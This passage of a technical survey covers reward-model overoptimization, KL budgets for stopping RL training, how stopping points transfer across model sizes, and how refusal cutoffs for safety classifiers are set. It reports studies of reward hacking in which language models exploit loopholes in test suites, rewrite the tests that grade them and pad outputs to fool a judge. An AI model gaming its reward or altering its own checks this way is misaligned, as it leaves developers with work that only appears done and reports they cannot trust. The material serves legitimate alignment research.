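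It also assumes that the curves have the right shape, which is less certain for reinforcement learning than the good fits suggest. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the true reward. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but about the same as that of a quadratic in d, the best-of-n form. The choice between these last two hardly matters for describing a measured curve, but they predict very different shifts in the peak. Lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the budget by 56% under the quadratic in d and by 172% under the reinforcement learning formula.

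### Better reward models support larger budgets

Gao and colleagues held the policy and the amount of data fixed and found that the coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. In best-of-n, both a and b changed. In reinforcement learning, they could use the same a for every proxy, so the benefit of a larger proxy came entirely from a lower b.

As b falls steadily, the budget rises faster and faster. In the illustrative example, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 adds about 13 nats, and lowering it again to 0.3 adds another 86. Policy size seemed to matter much less. In the only comparison made, policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

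The amount of training data had a less regular effect. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Above that, more data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but a and b followed no clean trend. Repeating data didn't help. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons left the proxies' average prediction error at 0.684, close to the 0.693 that guessing gives, while one pass over 8,000 lowered it to 0.655. The researchers also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same prediction error on held-out comparisons are equally robust, whether the accuracy comes from size or from data. If that is right, held-out error would be a better guide to the budget than parameter count.

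In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues qualitatively reproduced these results with open models. They used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters. In their main experiments, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

Their runs show that a step count is a poor way to record a stopping point. The policy improved more slowly with the largest proxy, so they trained for 6,000 PPO steps instead of 3,000. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the steps about quadruples the divergence. At that rate, going from 7.4 to 20.1 nats takes only 65% more steps.

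A KL budget in nats is meaningful only if the estimator is specified. Coste and colleagues estimated the divergence as half the squared log ratio of a token's probabilities under the policy and the initial model. For a token that the policy has made twice as likely, this gives 0.24 nats, while the plain log ratio gives 0.69. The two estimators agree on average when the policy has changed little, but not when it has changed a lot.

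### Is a KL penalty just early stopping?

To test the KL penalty, Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size, using several values of the KL coefficient β. The curves of gold score against KL divergence overlapped. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, but its gold score there matched that of an unpenalized policy at the same divergence. In this setup, β and the KL budget both controlled how far the policy was optimized, so a developer did not need to tune both.

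At the same divergence, penalized policies had higher proxy rewards, and so a wider gap between proxy and gold scores. leogao guessed that this was because a penalized run needs more steps to reach the same divergence. Since the penalty widened the gap without raising the gold score, the researchers left it out of their other experiments.

They were less sure of this result than of the rest. The overlap appeared in other environments but disappeared under some other training settings. Lambert states the opposite as a general rule, that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL divergence but requires more steps. It is unclear which view the results of Coste and colleagues support. With noisy labels and a single reward model, they needed β = 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization, and performance suffered significantly. If the penalty only stopped training early, some coefficient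 should have stopped it at peak performance, but they may not have tried the right one.

They avoided the problem by training five reward models that differed only in their random seeds, then scoring each response by the lowest of the five scores or by their average minus a penalty for disagreement. With either method, β = 0.01 was enough to prevent overoptimization without notably reducing performance. The right β thus differed by a factor of 20 for reward models of the same size trained on the same data.

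The clearest evidence that distance from the initial policy isn't the only thing that matters comes from Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model, and replaced the reference policy with the current one at regular intervals. In theory, these resets should be equivalent to weakening the penalty. Each round multiplies the probability of a response with reward r by exp(r/β), where β is the penalty's strength, so i rounds multiply it by exp(i·r/β), the same as a single round with strength β/i.

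Resets gave a 1-billion-parameter policy higher gold scores at a given KL divergence than any fixed coefficient did. Its win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.2% to 78.1%. Ackermann and colleagues tested four policies, of which three improved and one stayed about the same. They think that continuing to train after the reward levels off moves the policy to regions where small changes in its weights barely affect the proxy reward, and where the proxy is more accurate. Whatever the explanation, a budget measured with one training method may be wrong for another, even with the same policy and reward model.

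A KL budget is also an imprecise way to keep a policy where its reward model is reliable, because it applies the same limit in every direction, while the reward model stays reliable much further in some directions than in others. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) found that runs with a KL penalty improved the gold score steadily only close to the starting policy. A method that instead discouraged responses outside the reward model's training distribution avoided overoptimization at larger divergences.

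In the worst case, even a very low limit on KL divergence from the reference policy is too high. Suppose the reference policy produces a certain nonsensical response once in 500 million samples, and the reward model mistakenly gives it 1,000 points. Raising its probability to 1% increases the KL divergence by only about 0.14 nats and the average proxy reward by 10 points. A curve with a gentle peak does not describe such a case, and a developer who monitored only the KL divergence would not notice the problem.

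### How the budget grows with preference data

Data had an irregular effect in the 2022 experiments, so developers had no rule for adjusting the budget when they collected more comparisons. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues published a square-root formula for this adjustment, based on a simplified model of the problem.

In their model, each possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is suitable for a given prompt with probability p. The developer chooses M pairs of responses to compare before seeing any labels. The policy then uses the labels and a budget of K nats to pick a suitable response.

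Two things limit the gain. One is the budget: a policy that moves K nats away from a starting policy that ignores reward can gain at most σ√(2K). The other is the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and nothing is known about the others. Even a policy that knew the true reward of every compared response could do no better than pick the best of those 2pM, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean. Together, the limits give

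gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Past K ≈ ln(2pM), further drift cannot help. This ceiling is the source of the extra 2.3 nats for ten times as many comparisons.

The proof that a policy can achieve such a gain supports a smaller increase. It uses about √(2M) responses and compares every pair, so the gain is governed by min{K, ln(p√(2M))}, which rises by only 1.15 nats for each tenfold increase in data. The 2.3-nat figure is therefore best read as the most a developer should add.

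The theory also can't be used to set the budget in the first place, because nobody knows p. With p = 0.01 and 300,000 comparisons, the data term is 8.7 nats in the upper bound and 2.0 nats in the achievable bound. The two bounds are much closer in terms of reward, and they differ by a factor of at most √2 for very large M.

The theorem doesn't predict a decline past the peak either, because its proof assumes the reward model is the best possible estimate given the labels. Optimizing harder against such an estimate brings no benefit but does no harm. Exceeding the budget is dangerous because real reward models have flaws, which the theory leaves out.

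Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Qwen3-4B-Instruct generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which they split into 300 pairs per prompt. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any n. They repeated the analysis for the optimal KL-penalized policy by applying its reweighting formula to the same responses.

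The peak score grew almost linearly with √(ln M). With clean labels and best-of-n, this relationship explained 99.2% of the variance for the smallest proxy, 98.9% for the middle one and 97.2% for the largest. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the clean ones, it explained between 94.7% and 96.3%. Growth in proportion to M or √M explained only 57% and 80% of the variance for the smallest proxy with clean labels.

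The experiments firmly support slow, roughly logarithmic growth, but support the exact square-root formula less firmly. For the smallest proxy, plain ln M fitted about as well as √(ln M), and slightly better with noisy labels. Each fit rests on only ten reward models, and √(ln M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a range over which the two curves look much alike. With clean labels, the square root did fit significantly better for the larger proxies.

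The researchers fitted the height of the peak but not its location, which is a bigger limitation for choosing a stopping point. The theory implies that K should grow like ln M, but these fits don't test that directly. The largest n they tried corresponds to 8.0 nats, while ln 300,000 is 12.6, so they could not have observed a peak at that budget.

They also trained no policies. Both methods only selected among or reweighted responses from one fixed reference policy, so an allowance of 2.3 nats may not carry over to reinforcement learning. The additional comparisons always came from new prompts, so the results may not apply to a developer who collects more labels on old ones.

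### Fresh comparisons and warning signs

New comparisons may be worth more if they concern the responses the policy gives partway through training. Gao and colleagues worked out what their curve implies if a developer retrains the reward model k times at equal distances along the way. Assuming that a and b stay the same and that distances add up across rounds, the gold score becomes

R = d(a − b ln d + b ln k)

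Setting the slope to zero puts the new peak at d\* = k·exp(a/b − 1), so both the best distance and the peak score are k times as large. In the illustrative case with b = 0.5, two rounds would raise the budget from 7.4 to 29.6 nats and the peak score from 1.36 to 2.72. These gains can't continue indefinitely. Gao and colleagues, who had not tested the formula, expect it to fail once the rounds become too short.

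A developer without a gold model needs another way to detect the peak during a run. Ackermann and colleagues found a possible signal in the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the reward pushes the policy's weights at each step. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the judge. Without any penalty, the policy learned to raise its scores by adding stray brackets and invented HTML tags. The judge's scores rose sharply, while true accuracy peaked early and then collapsed. The gradient norm rose when the policy began exploiting the judge.

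In the same experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9% after it. Accuracy ended at 55.5% with a KL penalty and at 67.8% with a direct penalty on the gradient norm. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the gradient norm could still miss some failures. If a reward model gives high scores to a broad range of wrong answers, the norm may stay low while the policy settles on those answers.

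## Whether the stopping point moves with policy size and capability

The evidence is mixed on whether the best KL budget measured on a small policy also works for a larger one. In the comparison that best isolates policy size, two policies of different sizes peaked at almost the same KL divergence. In other experiments, the larger policy passed its peak much sooner, or the smaller one did, or only the larger policies learned to exploit the proxy reward. Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in the kind of error in the proxy reward.

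### The same peak at two sizes

Gao and colleagues trained policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter reward model. The larger policy neither peaked at a smaller KL divergence nor got more out of each training step, though they thought it might overoptimize faster in one of these ways. Both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same too. The results were similar when they repeated the reinforcement learning runs with a 3-billion-parameter reward model.

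The larger policy started with a higher gold score than the smaller one and gained less before its peak. If the fitted reinforcement learning curve holds for both, equal peak distances mean that the policies have the same ratio a/b, so the larger policy's a and b must both be smaller by the same factor. Its gain would then be a constant fraction of the smaller policy's at every distance, and both policies would fall back to their starting scores at about 7.4 times the KL at which they peaked.

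A smaller gain with an unchanged gap is roughly what random error in the reward model would produce. Take the earlier example in which the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and let both have a standard deviation of 1. A policy that uses 2 nats as efficiently as possible gains 1.41 points of true reward, and its proxy reward overstates that gain by another 1.41. Suppose a larger policy's answers are more uniform in quality, so the standard deviation of the true reward is 0.8. The same 2 nats then yield only 1.00 points of true reward, but the overstatement rises only slightly, to 1.56. But this simple model has no peak, so it can't explain why the two peaks coincided.

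Gao and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the reweighting formula for the KL-penalized optimum. The formula resembles Bayesian inference, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. A larger policy may start with a better prior, a more accurate model of the human demonstrations, and then undergo the same update. The formula describes training with a KL penalty, which these runs lacked, but in the same setup a penalty had acted much like early stopping.

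They also caution that they tried only two sizes and might have missed a trend. A slow trend could easily go unnoticed across a fivefold difference in size. If the best budget fell by 10% with each fivefold increase, the two curves would look alike, but after a thousandfold increase the best budget would be 36% smaller. A developer who kept the old budget would still lose only about 3% of the peak gain, because the curve is so flat near its top. A smooth drift in the best budget is therefore a minor problem, though an abrupt change would be much worse.

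### Stops in steps and stops in nats

A stopping point expressed in training steps would have transferred less well in the same experiment. After the same number of steps, the 6-billion-parameter policy had moved less far from its starting point than the smaller policy, so a step count tuned on the smaller policy would have stopped the larger one too early.

That mistake usually does little harm. Suppose the larger policy's KL divergence is 30% lower than the smaller policy's at the old step count. Since the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, the larger policy needs about 20% more steps to reach the smaller policy's divergence. If the developer stops at the old count anyway, the larger policy still gets about 99% of its peak gain.

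More recent experiments found a much larger shift, in the opposite direction. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) describes training policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters against a fixed generative reward model, a language model that writes its judgment as text. With a judge that reasoned before giving its verdict, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320. The 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter policies peaked near the end of the recorded training. The largest policy also reached the highest peak, so it was the best if stopped in time. With a judge that gave only a verdict, scores rose with policy size across all sizes tested.

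A developer who took the 320-step stop from the 4-billion-parameter policy would train the 8-billion-parameter one for almost 2.5 times as many steps as it took to peak. These peaks are given in steps, so they don't show whether the larger policy has a smaller KL budget. If the larger policy moved away from its starting point 2.5 times as fast, measured by the distance d, both peaks came at the same KL divergence and a budget in nats would have transferred. If both policies moved at the same speed, the larger one peaked at about a sixth of the smaller one's KL divergence, and neither kind of stop would have transferred. The paper suggests that larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but notes that the curves do not identify a mechanism.

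Step counts also depend on the learning rate, the batch size and the algorithm, any of which a developer may change for a larger model. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved, whichever settings were used, so it is the better unit for carrying a stopping point to a new model size, although the best value may still differ between sizes.

### Direct preference methods

Smaller policies overoptimize first in one family of methods, which includes direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO needs no separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the optimal policy so that, up to a constant, the reward of a response y is β ln[p(y)/q(y)]. Training then adjusts the policy until these implied rewards predict which response in each pair people preferred.

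*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* compared DPO with two variants, IPO and SLiC, on Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers tried seven values of β for each method and size, using 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. GPT-4 judged how often the models' summaries beat human-written ones on 256 held-out posts.

With the same β, the smallest model ended up much further from its reference policy than the larger ones did and began to overoptimize almost immediately. The largest was less prone to overoptimization and showed little or none under IPO, which trains toward a fixed margin between the two responses in a pair. A KL budget tuned on the smallest model would therefore have been too strict for the largest, which is safer than being too loose.

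The best stopping point, measured by the amount of data, seemed to change less. At all three sizes, performance tended to decline after the first quarter of the data, or about 180 steps, especially in runs with a weak KL constraint. But the researchers compared only a few evenly spaced checkpoints, so they could have missed a substantial shift between checkpoints.

These results need not contradict the finding that policy size hardly matters, because the two experiments varied different things. In DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy means a larger reward model. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models support larger budgets even when the policy stays the same size.

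The errors in the smaller models also suggest a reward-model problem. Response length predicted implied reward much better in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the two larger ones, which means the smallest model had learned a cruder approximation of what people prefer. The experiment can't separate this effect from any effect of policy size itself.

### Flaws that only some policies exploit

The errors considered so far are mostly diffuse, such as a slight preference for long answers. Other rewards contain a specific flaw that lets a policy earn full reward without doing the task. Gao and colleagues warned that deliberate manipulation of the reward could break their trends, and cited evidence of sudden changes in other kinds of reinforcement learning. Agents in that research became more capable through larger models, finer control over actions, less noisy observations and longer training.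 More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. In some cases, behavior changed qualitatively once capability passed a threshold, and true reward dropped sharply.

Language models trained to write code show a similar pattern. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) rewarded models for the share of tests they passed in an incomplete test suite with three known loopholes. They measured the true reward with a complete suite, and counted a solution as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the incomplete suite and less than 10% on the complete one. With the same flawed reward and training budget, the final hack rate was 8% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 48% at 7 billion parameters and 65% at 14 billion.

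Beigi and colleagues describe this as a threshold-like pattern. The hacking rate rises from 8% at 1.5 billion parameters to 48% at 7 billion, but they tested no model in between, so a steady climb would fit the data equally well. The further rise to 65% at 14 billion may be only partly due to size, because the 7-billion-parameter figure appears to come from a model without instruction tuning and the 14-billion-parameter figure from one with it. The instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model hacked more than 48% of the time, so the gap between the two instruction-tuned models would be smaller.

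In the main run, with the 14-billion-parameter model, the best stopping point was near step 100, when the true reward peaked at 0.49. The true reward later fell to 0.12, while the proxy reward climbed to 0.86. Sustained hacking, which the researchers defined as a hack rate of at least 25% in two consecutive evaluations, began only near step 164.

The behavior in between looks more like ordinary overoptimization. A growing share of solutions passed the incomplete test suite but only part of the complete one, which suggests the model was fitting its code to the tests it faced while still attempting the task. A developer who waited for frequent, obvious cheating would have stopped more than 60 steps too late.

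The comparison across sizes gives hack rates at the end of training, not the step or KL divergence at which each model's true reward peaked. It shows that training past the stopping point can do much more harm with a larger model, but not that the stopping point comes earlier.

Other experiments found less hacking in larger models. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. Their most flawed reward checked only the structure of a response and strongly favored refusals. A 235-billion-parameter model judged which responses were hacks. The hack rate fell from 42.6% at 2 billion parameters to 33.2% at 4 billion, 19.1% at 8 billion and 18.3% at 32 billion.

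Increasing model size alone did not make this reward safe. Even the largest model gave worse responses than before reinforcement learning in 54.9% of comparisons. Adding a check for keywords from a reference answer lowered the hack rate at every size, to 25.5% for the smallest model and 11.9% for the largest.

Yao and colleagues also found that the choice of training algorithm may not carry over from small models to larger ones. They used an extreme reward, given only for one exact refusal phrase. With 2-billion-parameter models, the DAPO algorithm had a hack rate of 67.2%, about the same as RLOO's and much higher than GRPO's. At 8 billion parameters, DAPO's rate fell to 45.5%, about the same as GRPO's, while RLOO's hardly changed. A developer who rejected DAPO after small-scale tests would have ruled out one of the more robust options for the larger model.

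Parameter count is also a poor measure of the capability that matters here. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, warns that comparing hack rates across models can't isolate the effect of size, because training, prompts and tasks also differ. In one of its examples, DeepSeek-V3 hacked 0.6% of the time on a test of cheating with tools, while R1-Zero, a closely related model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning, hacked 13.9% of the time. Both models have the same number of parameters, so size can't explain the difference.

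A policy may also be able to cheat but do so less than others. Beigi and colleagues asked trained models whether given solutions were correct, whether a limited set of tests would accept them, and why. Among the models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 answered best, but its hack rate of 48% was lower than the other instruction-tuned models' rates. The researchers think its safety training partly suppressed the cheating.

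### When honest work pays enough

A more capable policy is also better at the task itself, which can keep it from cheating. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave two small models, Phi-4-mini (4 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion), write access to the tests that graded their code, without prompting them to use it. A response earned 0.5 points if its code compiled and another 3 if it passed every test.

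Both models went through the same three phases with each of five random seeds:

- During roughly the first 10 steps, many responses rewrote the tests, but most of these attempts failed because the new tests still included cases that the model's own code couldn't pass.
- Until about step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success.
- After that they returned to rewriting the tests, this time so that any code would pass.

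By the end of training, Phi-4-mini hacked 99.9% of the time and Llama 78.9%.

The rewards explain this order. A failed rewrite earns 0.5 points if the code compiles, and a working rewrite earns 3.5. Phi-4-mini solved about 15% of the problems after training without write access, which gives honest attempts that compile an average of 0.95 points. Honest work therefore earns more than failed cheating but much less than successful cheating.

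Wu and Tang suspected that the models went back to cheating because honest attempts earned reward too rarely. They tested this by switching from medium and hard problems to easy and medium ones. Phi-4-mini then kept solving problems honestly throughout, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, still returned to cheating. In another test, they limited how many of the 256 responses at each step could earn credit for a correct solution. As they lowered the limit from 50 to 10, both models turned to cheating sooner.

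A working rewrite of the tests would have earned 3.5 points on the easier problems too, so a higher reward for honesty doesn't explain why Phi-4-mini stayed honest. More likely, honest attempts succeeded often enough that the model stopped trying to rewrite the tests before it found a version that worked.

If so, greater capability affects the stopping point in two opposing ways. It makes honest solutions more common, which delays or prevents cheating, but it also makes a working exploit easier to find, which makes cheating start earlier. The balance also depends on the difficulty of the training problems, because developers often give a stronger model harder problems, which can make honest rewards as scarce as they were for the weaker one.

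The study compares model sizes only on a small scale, within one family. Under the same conditions, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model ended with a hack rate of 79.0% and an 8-billion-parameter one with 75.2%. Doubling the size changed the hack rate little, even though the larger model was somewhat better at honest coding.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) also found that cheating started when true reward stopped rising. It trained several models in an environment that allowed cheating, and some never cheated. Among those that did, true reward plateaued when cheating started for a 3-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter coding model, and dropped for two others of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The plateaus fit the idea that policies start cheating when honest work stops increasing their reward. But cheating could also have caused the plateaus, since a policy that gets full reward by cheating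 gains little reward from getting better at the task.

### Diffuse errors and rare flaws

In the experiments with known flaws, hack rates rose, fell or hardly changed with size:

| Experiment | Flaw in the reward | Final hack rate by policy size |
|---|---|---|
| Beigi and colleagues | Incomplete tests with loopholes | 8% (1.5B), 48% (7B), 65% (14B) |
| Yao and colleagues | Refusals score well | 42.6% (2B), 33.2% (4B), 19.1% (8B), 18.3% (32B) |
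| Wu and Tang | The policy can rewrite the tests | 79.0% (4B), 75.2% (8B) |

One explanation fits most of this evidence. Diffuse reward-model error affects many ordinary responses, so policies of every size encounter it immediately and may exploit it at about the same rate per nat. Exploiting a specific flaw can require an unusual response that a larger policy produces occasionally but a small one never does. Reinforcement learning reinforces only responses the policy samples, so a small policy may train for a long time without finding the flaw.

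This would also explain how gradual improvements in capability could cause sudden changes in behavior. Wu and Tang's runs sampled 256 responses at each of 200 steps, or 51,200 responses per run. If a working exploit appears once in a million responses, it has only a 5% chance of appearing during a run. If a more capable policy produces it once in 10,000 responses, the chance is over 99%, and it first appears after about 40 steps on average. Once the exploit appears, its high reward makes it more common.

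The effect on a KL budget is smaller. A policy that uses an exploit almost all the time must diverge from the reference policy by about ln(1/q) nats, where q is the exploit's probability under the reference policy. That is 13.8 nats for an exploit that appears once in a million responses and 9.2 nats for one that appears once in 10,000. This hundredfold increase in q shortens the average wait for the exploit a hundredfold but lowers the required KL divergence by only a third. This is another reason to prefer stopping points set in nats, although occasional use of an exploit still requires very little KL divergence.

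If the explanation is right, a KL budget measured on a small policy is a reasonable first guess for a larger one with respect to diffuse error, but it provides almost no information about flaws that the small policy could not exploit.

The matching peaks of the two GPT-3 policies support the part about diffuse error. The results of Yao and colleagues also fit, at least partly. Any model can refuse a request, so even the smallest policy could exploit their reward, and there was no threshold for larger ones to cross. But the explanation doesn't predict that hacking should fall with size. Larger policies may have moved less far during training, as the 6-billion-parameter policy did, but testing that would require hack rates at equal KL divergences.

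Another experiment by Beigi and colleagues suggests that finding an exploit takes up much of the time before hacking begins. After the 14-billion-parameter model had learned to hack, they trained it for 80 steps with the complete test suite as the reward, which lowered its hack rate to 3%. When they restored the flawed reward, sustained hacking returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A stopping point based on a fresh model's step count would have come far too late for this model, even though it was the same size and had a low hack rate.

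The explanation has to change to fit Wu and Tang's results. Models of only 3 and 4 billion parameters tried to rewrite the tests from the first step but had no method that worked. The important factor is how often a policy samples a successful exploit, which depends on its skill as well as its inclination to cheat.

The early peak in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* is the hardest result to interpret. The 8-billion-parameter policy may have found a specific weakness in the judge that the smaller policies missed, which would support the explanation. Or it may have exploited the same diffuse errors at a smaller KL divergence, which would count against it. Reading the responses from just after each policy's peak and measuring the divergence there could show which happened.

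Further experiments could test the two halves of the explanation separately. For diffuse error, researchers could train policies of four or more sizes against one separate reward model and plot true reward against KL divergence. If the peaks moved steadily with size and the responses showed no new kind of exploit, policies of different sizes would be exploiting diffuse error at different rates.

For specific flaws, researchers could show a small policy a few working exploits before reinforcement learning begins. If failure to sample exploits is the obstacle, the small policy should then hack about as much as a large one. If it still rarely hacked, something else would be limiting it.

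Researchers could also remove the flaw and check whether the large policy's peak returns to the small policy's KL divergence. They would have to remove every flaw the policy can exploit. When Beigi and colleagues closed two of their three loopholes partway through training, the 14-billion-parameter model switched to the remaining one. Within 60 steps it was using that loophole in 49% to 61% of its solutions, depending on which one they left open.

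## Refusal cutoffs and the costs that set them

The best refusal cutoff depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, so a cutoff that suited a small model can be wrong for a more capable one even if the classifier works as well as before.

### From a score to a refusal

A service that filters requests can mistakenly block a harmless request, which is a false positive, or answer a harmful one, which is a false negative.

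Precision is the share of blocked requests that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful requests that the service blocks. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 requests are harmful, and the service blocks 2,000 requests, 800 of them harmful. Its precision is 40% and its recall is 80%. The other 1,200 requests it blocks are harmless, and they make up about 1.2% of all harmless requests. Lowering the cutoff would raise recall but usually reduce precision, since requests with lower scores are more often harmless.

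When Meta trained its Llama 2 chat models in 2023, it counted a response as unsafe if a safety reward model scored it below 0.15. Meta reported that on its safety test set, 89% of the responses this cutoff flagged were unsafe (a precision of 0.89), but the cutoff missed 45% of the unsafe responses (a recall of 0.55).

Meta used this cutoff to choose a reward during training, not to refuse users' requests. A second reward model scored helpfulness. The policy's reward was the safety score if researchers had tagged the prompt as likely to draw unsafe responses or if the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. If an unsafe response to an untagged prompt scored 0.2 for safety, it was therefore rewarded only for helpfulness.

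The precision of 0.89 applies only to data with about the same share of unsafe responses as the test set. In Meta's safety comparisons, about 44% of the responses were unsafe. If the test set had the same mix, the cutoff wrongly flagged about 5% of safe responses. On a service where only 1% of responses are unsafe, the same cutoff would still have a recall of 0.55, but its precision would be about 9%.

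### The cutoff that costs least

Suppose that a classifier outputs a calibrated probability p that a request is harmful, so that 20% of the requests it scores at 0.2 really are harmful. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Refusing the request then costs (1 − p)·C_FP on average, and answering it costs p·C_FN. Refusing is cheaper when

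(1 − p)·C_FP < p·C_FN, or p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a false positive costs 1 and a false negative costs 9, the best cutoff is a 0.10 probability of harm, so the service should refuse a request that has a 15% chance of being harmful. If a more capable model raises the cost of a false negative to 99, the best cutoff drops to 0.01.

The effect on users depends on how well the classifier separates the two groups. For illustration, suppose that its underlying scores follow normal curves with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for harmless requests and 3 for harmful ones. If 1% of 100,000 requests are harmful, the two cutoffs give these results:

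| Cutoff | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered | Total cost if C_FN = 9 | Total cost if C_FN = 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1,064 | 242 | 3,200 | 25,000 |
| 0.01 | 6,614 | 67 | 7,200 | 13,200 |

Keeping the 0.10 cutoff for the more capable model makes the total cost almost twice as high as necessary. Moving the cutoff only partly solves the problem, since the total cost is still four times what it was with the weaker model and the service refuses six times as many harmless requests. A better classifier would help much more. If it separated the groups by 4 points instead of 3, the 0.01 cutoff would refuse about 2,250 harmless requests and answer 23 harmful ones, for a total cost of 4,500.

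The rule is more useful for showing which way to move a cutoff than for choosing its exact value. For a catastrophe that has never happened, C_FN is a guess, and a tenfold error in it changes a small cutoff about tenfold. The costs also differ by subject. A more capable model makes help with a cyberattack much more dangerous, but help with an insulting poem hardly more so. The cutoff for insults may therefore carry over to that model while the cutoff for cyberattacks needs to fall sharply.

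### When the mix of requests changes

Even if the costs stay the same, a classifier's probabilities are calibrated only for a particular mix of requests. Suppose a classifier is calibrated on traffic in which 1% of requests are harmful, so the odds of harm are 1 to 99 before it reads a request. If it then gives a request a score of 0.5, which means even odds, the request's content has multiplied the odds by 99. On a service where only 0.1% of requests are harmful, the odds start at 1 to 999, and the same content raises them to 99 to 999, a probability of about 0.09.

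In general, if π is the share of harmful requests,

new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) cites Saerens and colleagues for this way of adjusting a classifier's outputs. In the example, a developer who wants to refuse requests with at least a 10% chance of harm must raise the cutoff on the old scores from 0.10 to 0.53. At the old cutoff, the service would refuse requests with a chance of harm as low as 1.1%.

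A model can also become underconfident, as in an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) where one class grows from 20% to 35% of the data. By the formula above, a score of 0.5 for that class would then correspond to a probability of 0.68.

A more capable model could change both the share of requests that are harmful and the costs of errors. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it wrote that the model's abilities would be valuable to many adversaries, including people who could profit from cyberattacks. Suppose such a model raises the harmful share of requests from 0.1% to 1% and C_FN from 9 to 99. The best cutoff on scores calibrated for the old traffic then falls from 0.10 to 0.001.

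The formula assumes that harmless requests keep getting the same scores, which may not be true either. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, set cutoffs to flag 5% of harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and then applied them to harmless prompts from real users. One of their detectors, MTK, compares a prompt's internal representation in the model with those of stored harmful and harmless examples. It flagged 23.6% of the real users' prompts with Llama 2, 11.6% with Llama 3, 27.2% with Mistral and 25.2% with Vicuna. The researchers set each cutoff with only 200 prompts, but the resulting sampling error has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, far too small to explain the gap.

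Recalibrating on real users' prompts controlled false positives better, but it also showed that the detectors caught few attacks of some kinds. Some of the good detection results had therefore depended on refusing far more harmless requests than intended. All four models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the differences between them don't show a trend with size.

Changing traffic can also make the classifier itself less accurate, in which case moving the cutoff may not be enough. A classifier also enforces the rules it learned in training, even if the service has different ones. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) addresses both problems by estimating the probability that each decision conflicts with the service's rules and reversing the decisions most likely to be wrong. Across three classifiers and two datasets, this caught up to 81% of the unsafe content that the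 classifier alone had missed.

### When a score no longer means the same thing

Many classifiers are poorly calibrated to begin with. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models (language models trained as safety classifiers) on 12 public datasets. They grouped predictions by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, a measure called expected calibration error. WildGuard had the lowest average error for prompts, at 14.4 percentage points, and MD-Judge had the lowest for responses, at 11.4. The models tended to be overconfident.

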